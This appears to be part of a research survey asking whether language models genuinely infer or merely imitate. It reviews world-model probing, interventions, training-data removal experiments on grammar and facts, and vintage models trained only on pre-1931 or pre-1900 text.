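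Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling apart two boards that allow the same moves, so training did little to make the models distinguish them. This failure is more informative than the one with forces because it shows what the models had learned instead of the full board.

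Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with orbits largely on the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found only a rough map of space inside it, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly use the law of gravity, which depends on them.

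They made three changes. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, it learned to fit ellipses, like Kepler. The third change was to let it see only the most recent positions. Liu and colleagues report that it then represented forces, like Newton. The reason is that, over a short time Δt,

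next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given a long stretch of a planet's orbit can continue the curve without calculating the acceleration. One given only two positions has to calculate it, and it depends on the planet's distance from the sun.

A transformer can learn forces from orbits, but the researchers had to choose conditions that favoured learning forces. None of the three changes gives the network the law of gravity, though limiting it to recent positions builds in an important assumption of Newtonian physics. Fitting an ellipse is also a general rule, and it is correct for a single planet orbiting a star. A model that finds this rule has made a good inference about orbits, though it doesn't help with forces.

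*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive ways of adapting a model can corrupt the physics it has already learned. If fine-tuning did this to the orbit model, the wrong forces would come partly from the test. But Vafa and colleagues also ask whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task, and their result on that question holds whether or not fine-tuning corrupted the model.

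### Data that favour steps

The form of the training data also affects whether a model works in steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that models learn to reason step by step when each new token depends on only a little of the preceding text, and rely on recognising overall patterns when it depends on a lot.

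One reason is that there are far fewer steps to learn than whole solutions. Suppose a solution is a path through ten stages, with ten possible situations at each stage, and any situation can lead to any at the next. There are then 10 billion possible paths but only 900 individual steps. A model that learns the steps can join them into solutions it has never seen. In the researchers' experiments, small transformers learned more than 95% of the possible paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

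Joining learned steps is recombination in a sense, but the model joins two steps only where the first produces the situation from which the second starts. For example, if a line of working contains the whole current equation, it has everything needed to derive the next line. When the model joins "A is north of" to C without checking for B, no intermediate result connects them.

Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions wrote out the new equation after every operation, while others listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides".

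| Written working | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New equation after every operation | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| None | 56.4% |

Listing the operations hardly helped, and 16.6% of the correct answers from that version came after incorrect working. The version that wrote every equation never reached a correct answer through wrong steps. When the researchers inserted an equation from another problem into its working, it tended to drop the original problem and solve the new one, so its next steps depended on the inserted equation.

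This dependence can lower accuracy when the working is disrupted. The researchers also inserted random operations, which a careful solver would have to undo. With a 20% chance of an insertion at each step, the version that wrote every equation solved 333 problems. The version that listed only operations solved 473, because its answers had never depended much on its working. Testing only whether answers are robust could therefore favour pattern recognition over reasoning.

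Larger models also seem to work from recent text. When Qwen3-14B was limited to the question and the latest 70 tokens of its working, it kept 75% of its usual accuracy on school word problems. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got none right. This suggests that each step depends mainly on the steps just before it, although it doesn't show how the model computes each step.

### What intervention shows that probing does not

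A probe is a simple program used to read information, such as the name of a city, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but it may not affect the network's answer. An intervention tests for such an effect by changing the internal activity and measuring what happens to the answer.

Wang and colleagues found that information can be detectable in a network's activity before it has much effect on the answer. They read the network's activity while it answered questions like the one about Barack's wife, and could easily detect Michelle even when the network was still mostly memorising. They then replaced this activity with activity recorded from a question about a different relation, such as Barack's boss. This rarely changed the answer early in the grokking stage, but changed it much more often later. A probe alone would have suggested that the network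 was reasoning through Michelle from the start.

Probes can also miss structure that is present in a network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers looked for the same waves as in addition, the networks seemed to use a dense mix of all of them, but a few clear frequencies appeared once the researchers looked for waves in the exponents.

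Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may recover several different descriptions of a situation from the same activity, but it can't show which one the model uses. For the Othello models, a partial description of the board was enough to find the legal moves. The researchers therefore preferred to test how a model extends a small amount of new data.

Interventions also have weaknesses. If researchers suppress the model's representation of Texas, the model may still get from Dallas to Austin directly, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it never uses Texas. An artificial change can also create activity that would never occur naturally. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, replacing Texas with something other than an American state sometimes required a much stronger intervention. They also note that their method guarantees some of an intervention's internal effects, and they put most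 trust in changes to the model's output. "Sacramento" is convincing because it is a change in the output and because the researchers could say in advance which capital should appear.

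## Does a model recover what was deliberately removed from its training data?

Changing the activity inside a trained network shows which internal steps an answer depends on. To find out which training evidence the answer depends on, researchers can delete something from the training data, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and test whether it still gets the missing item right. Every deletion requires another training run, so most of these experiments study grammar, which small models can learn fairly well.

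### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", in which the singular "a" goes with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small transformers on a corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They searched the corpus and found 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They deleted all of these, repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size, and trained new models.

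The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model had to score each correct phrase above four damaged versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score was

[log P(phrase) − log Q(phrase)] / number of tokens

where P is the probability the model gives the phrase after the preceding words, and Q is its probability based only on how common each word is. Subtracting log Q stops a phrase from winning just because its words are common.

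Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and those that had never seen the construction got 47%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words got none right. The 47% is well above chance, whether chance is 6.25% or 20%. Misra and Mahowald's figure of 6.25% treats the four comparisons in each item as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, which would have the highest of the five scores 20% of the time if the scores were in random order.

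In another version, the researchers replaced every such phrase with a scrambled one, like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this data scored about 43% on the correct order and 37% on a matching test of the scrambled order. They did better on an order they had never seen than on one they had seen more than 2,000 times, which copying can't explain.

### Removing the supporting evidence too

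The 47% shows that the models could partly fill the gap, but not what they used to fill it. The preference might have come from the network's design, or from a few phrases that the search had missed. Misra and Mahowald therefore also deleted phrases that might support the construction:

| Also deleted | Example | Utterances | Further drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase with a word like "the" | "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
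| "A few", "a couple" and similar | "a few days" | 55,373 | Large |
| All amounts treated as singular, including those above | "five miles is a long way" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" | "a beautiful day" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | | 571,874 | Small |

In this second removal, deleting amounts treated as singular made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average, while deleting nine times as many random utterances had little effect. If the models' preference came from the network's design or from missed phrases, deleting "a few days" should have made no more difference than deleting other text. The preference therefore depended partly on examples in which English treats a plural amount as one thing. Deleting the related phrases had much less effect when "a beautiful five days" and similar phrases stayed in the training data.

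The first row of the table is evidence against simple recombination. The easiest way to build the new phrase from pieces would be to change "the" to "a" in "the beautiful five days", yet deleting such phrases had almost no effect. Copying the pattern of "a few days" too closely would also lead to "a five days", which the test counts as an error. The large drop in the fourth row is less informative, because the simple model that counts four-word sequences showed it too. The other deletions hardly affected that model.

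### Finding the evidence sentence by sentence

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the method to fifteen grammatical phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. For each phenomenon, they removed the direct evidence (the sentences that contain it) from a Wikipedia corpus. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that these removals generally had modest effects. The models must therefore have learned from indirect evidence, sentences that bear on the phenomenon without containing it, but the experiment did not identify those sentences.

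For each of the fifteen phenomena, Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find the 60,000 most influential training sentences that did not contain it. They then deleted those sentences and trained the model again. Accuracy always fell further than when they deleted random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences that shared vocabulary with the test items lowered accuracy less than deleting the influential ones.

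One test item requires a model to prefer "themselves" to "itself" at the end of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The reflexive refers to "patients", but the singular noun "couch" is closer to it. An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which follows the same rule but has no clause inside its subject. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions for a grammatical phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but their vocabulary was only 15 to 33% more similar to that of the test items.

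Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the training data. Dai and colleagues' experiment therefore shows what helps a model learn a rule when direct examples are also present, which may differ from what the model uses when there are none. The largest drops also tended to be in phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

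Some models fail to use indirect evidence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added invented words to the training data. With X standing for an invented word, models learned from sentences like "X loves herself" but not from ones like "X helping the child loves herself", where they would have to work out whom "herself" refers to.

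### Removing a construction or removing its words

How well a model fills a gap depends a good deal on what the researchers delete. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, studied sentences like "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". This construction occurs fewer than 300 times in the corpus that Misra and Mahowald used. The researchers deleted it along with "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention", and tested whether models still knew its rules. In separate runs, they deleted every sentence that contained the word "let" or the word "alone":

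| Rule | Nothing deleted | Four constructions deleted | "Let" deleted | "Alone" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a negative such as "not" | 98.6% | 91.9% | 71.8% | 85.5% |
| It cannot join two full clauses | 88.1% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| It cannot follow "It is", as in "It is the red box let alone the blue box that I couldn't lift" | 96.5% | 93.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. The models needed the construction's words in their training data, but not the construction itself. Scivetti and colleagues suspect that the remaining success with negatives comes from a shortcut, since even models trained without either word scored 62.9%.

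The models did not learn what the "let alone" construction means. "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier, but the models got only 4.9% of such items right even when nothing was removed from their training data. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, got 94%. Because the small models did not learn the meaning even from direct examples, their failure provides little evidence about whether a model can recover what was removed.

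Sindlinger and colleagues ran the largest removal experiment on grammar, with up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. At that size, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of four phenomena:

| Correct form | Incorrect form | Full data | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
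| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |

The filters explain much of the apparent contradiction with Misra and Mahowald. For the first two phenomena, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences by searching for the words involved, such as "himself". A model that has hardly ever seen "himself" has little evidence, apart perhaps from the spelling, that it refers to a male. A model can sometimes derive a deleted construction from the sentences that remain, but it has less to go on when the construction's words have been deleted too.

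The last two results are harder to interpret. The models had barely learned the question rule even from the full data. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "there are" missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences, and more of these missed sentences remain in a larger corpus. With only 68 million tokens, the same removal lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 68.5%. The apparent recovery at 5.6 billion tokens may therefore be partly due to sentences the filter missed.

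### Is abstract similarity still mimicry?

A sceptic could accept these results and still say that the models only rely on similarity at a more abstract level. "A beautiful five days" resembles "a few days" because both treat a plural amount as a unit. A model that groups phrases by this feature will rate the new phrase above scrambled ones without inferring a rule.

The models may well work that way, but that is not necessarily mimicry. In grammar, shared structure can be evidence. Phrases such as "a few days" show that English speakers sometimes treat plural amounts as units, which is a reason to expect them to accept "a beautiful five days". A model that relies on such evidence infers in the looser sense. Buckner's lower bound on inference also allows a reasoner to judge by similarity. None of these experiments tests for inference in the stricter sense.

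The model would be mimicking if it followed the resemblance whether or not the evidence supported the result. "A blue five pencils" has the same form as "a beautiful five days", but people reject it because "blue" describes each pencil separately rather than the five as a group. The models trained without the construction also gave such phrases lower scores, which suggests that they responded to more than word order.

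*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) notes that most removal experiments investigate what helps a model accept a new form, not what stops it from accepting one. Both matter for inference, because a model should accept some new forms but not others, just as it should reverse some of the statements it learns but not all of them.

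### Removing facts and whole subjects

Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then deleted every sentence that named both halves of such a fact, here Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names, the sentences that named only one. After retraining, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

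Recovery was less complete than the total suggests, because the second model gained some facts while losing others. The first model got about 660 facts right. The second got 261 of those wrong and about 400 right, along with about 160 others that the first had got wrong. Some of those gains came from having fewer competing answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" largely gone, the second model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

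The 400 facts that survived are not all inferences either. The filter worked on single sentences and known names, so it would have missed a birthplace given in a sentence that began with "He". The test also listed possible answers, so a model could choose the right birthplace for someone with a French name if only one of the listed towns was French. This would be a modest inference from the name, but the model would not have recovered the fact.

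*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such clues help. The researchers took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had deleted information about 500 facts. Many of these facts were in the English text, so the model could fill the gap in Persian from what it had learned in English. When the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of a fact, most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian.

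The models seemed to recover much more when the wrong answers were random than when they were plausible, such as other Iranian cities in a question about an Iranian's birthplace. Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer also left enough information to raise the scores. A removal experiment can therefore overstate a model's ability to infer if the filter is too narrow or the questions are too easy.

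O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text about aspects of biology that someone could misuse. The stronger of their two filters deleted the more than 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. Models trained on the filtered data did not reconstruct the missing knowledge, although their general abilities were unaffected. They could still use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so the failure was not simply an inability to understand the subject.

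Some of the test questions were easier to answer by reasoning than others. One asked what had happened in particular experiments on a virus. Nobody could deduce most such results from general biology, so the missing facts are close to arbitrary. Another was general enough that a well-informed reader might work out the answer. But the filter was designed to delete too much rather than too little, so it probably also removed some of the evidence needed to answer such questions. The filter therefore resembles Misra and Mahowald's second removal more than their first.

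Models would be expected to fail on arbitrary gaps like these, so the failure is only weak evidence that they can't fill gaps that can be derived from the remaining data. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers had not trained them to reason in text before answering. A fairer test of reconstruction would remove a conclusion from the training data but leave its premises. Removing everything written after a certain date does something similar ("Can a model trained only on old texts reach later ideas?").

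### A model that has never read about consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for whether an AI system is conscious. As *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) describes it, developers would "box in" a system by denying it access to large parts of the internet. They would then see whether it talked about its own subjective experience or reasoned about consciousness in ways familiar from human philosophy. If the system had never read such talk, it could not be repeating what people had written.

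Current language models are not trained on data from which descriptions of consciousness have been removed. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that a model's descriptions of consciousness are much weaker evidence that it is conscious if its training data included such descriptions. He asks whether anyone could build a language model without training it on "anything in the vicinity".

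The grammar experiments show why this would be difficult. Even if developers deleted every discussion of consciousness, novels and letters would still describe pain, dreams and secret thoughts. A model might work out something like the philosophers' questions from these descriptions, much as other models learned about "a beautiful five days" from "a few days". Deleting those passages too would make the test stricter, but *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* warns that the system might then be unable to develop a rich enough vocabulary. If it had no words for experience, its failure to mention experience would be weak evidence that it had none. Similarly, models that had never seen "let" could hardly be expected to know the rules for "let alone".

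Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness: Promising but Flawed*, object that the test has an "audience problem". The test is meant to persuade people who doubt that a system built so differently from a brain could be conscious. But those people could, for the same reason, doubt that passing the test shows consciousness. Better filtering of the training data would not answer this objection, because they could doubt what a pass shows however the system achieved it.

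Nobody appears to have published a full run of the test. The closest attempt may be *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which starts with systems that have very little human language, rather than removing talk of consciousness from a large body of human text. It looks for ways of referring to themselves that the systems develop as they carry out tasks. This reduces the risk of leakage but makes it harder to ask the systems the questions Schneider and Turner had in mind.

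A full experiment would also need a second model with a comparable topic removed from its training data. Developers could remove all discussion of whether numbers exist, a question that doesn't require inner experience to raise. If the second model came up with the missing debate as readily as the first came up with questions about consciousness, filling gaps from related text would be enough to explain both results.

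## Can a model trained only on old texts reach later ideas?

Filtering training data by date is simpler than searching it for particular sentences. If every training document is older than a discovery, none can state it, but the documents still contain much of the evidence the discoverer had. Researchers use the term "vintage language model", which Levine and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, for a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date.

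Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the best-known test of this kind at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis considers this "Einstein test" a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

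Other researchers have worked out a more detailed test. Developers would submit the design of their system, and a committee of experts would then choose a historical discovery for it to attempt. The system would train on knowledge from before the discovery and receive a description of the problems scientists faced at the time, worded to avoid revealing which clues turned out to matter. It could request experiments, and human assistants would supply the results of any that were possible in that period. To pass, the system would have to reach the historical theory, an equivalent one or a better one.

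If a model trained only on texts from 1911 or earlier arrived at general relativity, that would be strong evidence of inference, because the model would have had no statement of the theory to copy. A failure would be much less informative. Almost none of the physicists who could read the same journals as Einstein in 1911 came close to the theory, and that doesn't show they could only imitate.

### GPT-1900 and the independent pulses

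Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, made an early attempt in 2026 with a project called Machina Mirabilis. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, less than 1/250 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Hla wanted to see whether the model could reach quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts listed the assumptions of classical physics and described observations that physicists later found hard to explain.

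One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint violet light can do this where bright red light can't. Einstein explained it in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, each with energy

E = hf

where f is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, and a packet of red light about 1.8. It takes about 2.3 to free an electron from sodium, so one violet packet is enough, while a red packet is too weak however many others arrive.

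张 reports in Science and Technology Daily that GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea that light comes in packets, but pulses alone don't explain why colour matters more than brightness. That requires the link between energy and frequency. Old books also contain Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have attached a familiar idea to the observation in the prompt. If it had inferred that light comes in packets, it should be able to draw further conclusions from E = hf, such as that the energy of the fastest electrons rises in a straight line with frequency. Experimenters confirmed this relationship only about a decade after Einstein's paper.

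Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Someone stands in a closed elevator in deep space while it accelerates upwards. If the person lets go of several objects from the same height, the floor meets them all at the same time, just as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that, within such a small space, acceleration and gravity are equivalent. This implies that gravity bends light, because a beam that crosses the accelerating elevator hits the far wall slightly lower than it would if the elevator were at rest. In an elevator three metres wide that accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth, the beam drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

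GPT-1900 also had partial success with this prompt, but it failed in most of its attempts at the new physics. According to 张, it usually imitated the phrasing of historical texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. Hla himself thinks parroting is the most likely explanation for its better answers.

Even those better answers may not come from old texts alone. Hla notes on the page for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard version's training data include some text from after 1900. He therefore trained a stricter version, then gave it five passes over physics texts from before 1900. The later stages were fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. But Luo and colleagues point out that modern language models wrote the answers Hla used to teach GPT-1900 to follow instructions. Those models' training data cover relativity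 and light quanta, so their answers could favour such ideas without naming them.

### What talkie can and can't foresee

Levine and colleagues released a larger model, talkie-1930, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published before it are in the public domain in the United States.

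They first measured how well talkie predicted descriptions of later events. They calculated its loss, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter), on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". The average loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. For a description of 100 letters, this difference makes the description of the later event about 100 trillion times less probable under the model. Llama 3.1, a modern model that was probably trained on text about nearly all of these events, showed no such rise at 1930.

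This is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked, but it does not show whether talkie can predict later events. The model may assign a low probability to a description of a space launch only because it contains unfamiliar words. To test this, researchers could pair each real event with a false one described in the same words, for instance by swapping the winner and loser of an election. If talkie assigned higher probabilities to the real outcomes, and the difference shrank for events further from 1930, it would be making some use of information about the world from its training texts.

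Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained only on old text could write Python, which did not exist in 1930. They put some Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked for new ones. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example.

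In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes messages with a five-place shift cipher, and Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the line from the prompt and correctly changed "+ 5" to "- 5". Levine and colleagues think this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions. That is plausible, since books from before 1931 explain both ciphers and subtraction, and the prompt showed how to write the rest in Python.

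But a model could also make the change by accident. Levine and colleagues measured how many problems each model would solve at least once in 100 attempts. A model that copied the example and had a 1% chance of changing the right sign in each attempt would have a 63% chance of solving the problem by this measure. It would be more informative to measure how often talkie makes the change. If it does so because decoding undoes encoding, it should write "- 5" much more often when the prompt asks for a decoder than when it asks for a second encoder.

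### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie has information about Roosevelt's presidency, which shows that a cutoff date is hard to enforce. Levine and colleagues had already used a program to discard documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the 13-billion-parameter model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material may get in because a library recorded the wrong date for a modern book, or because an editor afterwards added an introduction or footnotes to an old one.

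Transcription can also introduce leaks. Every text from 1930 had to be transcribed from paper, and older transcription software makes many errors. Newer software based on language models is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts into the text. They are therefore developing their own transcription software for historical documents.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into the training data of TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. The model could answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because the data included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library's catalogue dated every volume of that series to 1882, the year it began. An early version of the model also had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal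 of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. For Czechoslovakia, the model gave the day as November 27, but the volume has October 18. The year had apparently leaked, and the model seems to have made up the day and month.

To measure leakage more widely, Luo and colleagues described historical events to several models and asked for further information. The table shows how often the models supplied something correct that was not in the question:

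| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The figures in the last column are low, and some of the answers they count may be lucky guesses. But the models also fail to recall many events that their training data do cover, so the data may include more later events than the models can recall. Larger models recall more of their training data, and Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as vintage models grow.

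They also took precautions against less obvious leaks. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gives each common word its own token. One built from modern text would reveal which words later became common, so Luo and colleagues built theirs from the old corpus. When they trained TypewriterLM to answer questions, they accepted only answers whose words, apart from function words such as "the", came from a historical passage. Levine and colleagues were less strict. They used old etiquette manuals and cookbooks for the first stage of talkie's post-training, but then had a current Claude model judge its answers. After such training, an earlier version of talkie began to answer in the numbered lists typical of modern websites.

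If a vintage model succeeds, even a modest chance of a leak makes its correct answer much weaker evidence of inference, as with the date of the railway station. For general relativity, the leak could be as small as a few sentences about curved space in a misdated yearbook. Leaks can't explain a failure, however, because they would only make the test easier.

### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that even a much larger language model would fail to invent general relativity. The title refers to a diagram Einstein drew in a letter. In it, an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, and logic leads from the axioms to consequences that people can compare with experience. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that neither induction nor deduction can make the jump.

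Induction could not have produced the axioms, on this account, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. Objects of different weights fall at the same rate because

mᵢa = m_g g

where mᵢ is an object's resistance to acceleration, m_g is the mass on which gravity acts, g is the strength of gravity and a is the resulting acceleration. If the two masses are equal, a equals g for every object. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion. The only known problem was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might well have preferred to add a planet rather than rebuild the theory of space and time.

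Deduction can't supply the axioms either, because it starts from them. But Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid an error that delayed Einstein for two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann almost found the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

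That leaves abduction, which Zahavy divides into two parts. Einstein first imagined what a person in the elevator would experience, then explained it by treating acceleration and gravity as the same thing. Zahavy argues that Einstein could do this because he knew what gravity feels like, while a language model has only text about it. He proposes connecting models to realistic simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable.

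Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, adds that great scientists often rely on convictions that go beyond the data. Michael Faraday's belief that God had created an orderly world led him to look for a connection between forces that seemed separate. Such a conviction works like an inductive bias. Neural networks have inductive biases too, but they may be the wrong ones.

The argument about errors has a similar weakness. It shows that predicting measurements would not have pushed a system towards relativity during training, but a trained model can also compare theories and look for conflicts between them. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice that the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Einstein's own search began with a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through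 fields. Zahavy is right that finding a conflict is easier than finding the axioms that resolve it, but a conflict does give the search a direction.

Zahavy also acknowledges that the puzzles in ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that includes ARC-AGI-3, require abduction. The solver has to guess each puzzle's rule from only a few examples. The large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 therefore counts against any claim that language models can't abduce at all. But Zahavy finds that these puzzles lack the first part of the jump, in which the scientist invents the situation that needs explaining.

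This part may not require a body. Everything the elevator illustrates can be put into words. In a gravitational field, all objects fall at the same rate, and in an accelerating elevator they also seem to. Someone who had only read about these two facts could notice that they match. The difficult part is thinking of the elevator and seeing that the match is important. Bodily experience may have helped Einstein with that, but Zahavy allows that in mathematics a jump could start from abstract objects, so physical sensation can't be essential to every jump.

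Zahavy's history also raises a problem for the Einstein test. Einstein had the idea behind the elevator in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model trained on everything available up to 1911 could therefore have read about the equivalence of acceleration and gravity. Hassabis's test would still be extremely hard, but it would mostly test the steps that Zahavy thinks a language model could manage. A 1906 cutoff would better test the jump to equivalence.

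For the same reason, GPT-1900's failure is weak support for Zahavy. Hla put the elevator in the prompt, so the model did not have to invent it. The model had trouble with the reasoning that follows, which means it lacked something more basic than the ability to jump.

### What a small model's failure can show

These vintage models do poorly on much easier problems than relativity. Luo and colleagues tested them on a multiple-choice benchmark of school science. On its harder questions, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. A model that can't answer school science questions will not discover general relativity, whether or not it can reason about simpler things.

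For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions that suit the old models better, based on texts from 1831 to 1930, including period textbooks. On the part that covers knowledge, drawing conclusions and admitting ignorance, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Talkie therefore often fails to answer even when everything it needs was available before its cutoff, so its failure to anticipate later ideas is unsurprising.

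Some of this weakness lies in expressing answers. Underwood and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to correct and incorrect answers. On this measure, talkie before post-training did best, choosing correctly on 44.0% of the same group of questions. When the same version had to write its own answers, it scored only 20.3. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that talkie has learned things it can't put into a usable answer. A vintage model might fail the Einstein test partly for this reason.

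The wording of the questions also affects scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense benchmark in early nineteenth-century language, changing "baking cookies", for example, to baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Modern tests therefore somewhat underestimate models trained on old texts, although Qwen3-4B still scored 18 points higher on the rewritten questions.

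Poor text quality is another handicap. On one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in talkie's training data, stray symbols interrupt many of the words. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

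Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computing, to separate the effect of the old text from that of size. The twin did better than talkie on average, especially on tests of knowledge, but about half of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. This suggests that cleaner or more recent text alone would not make a model of talkie's size a capable physicist.

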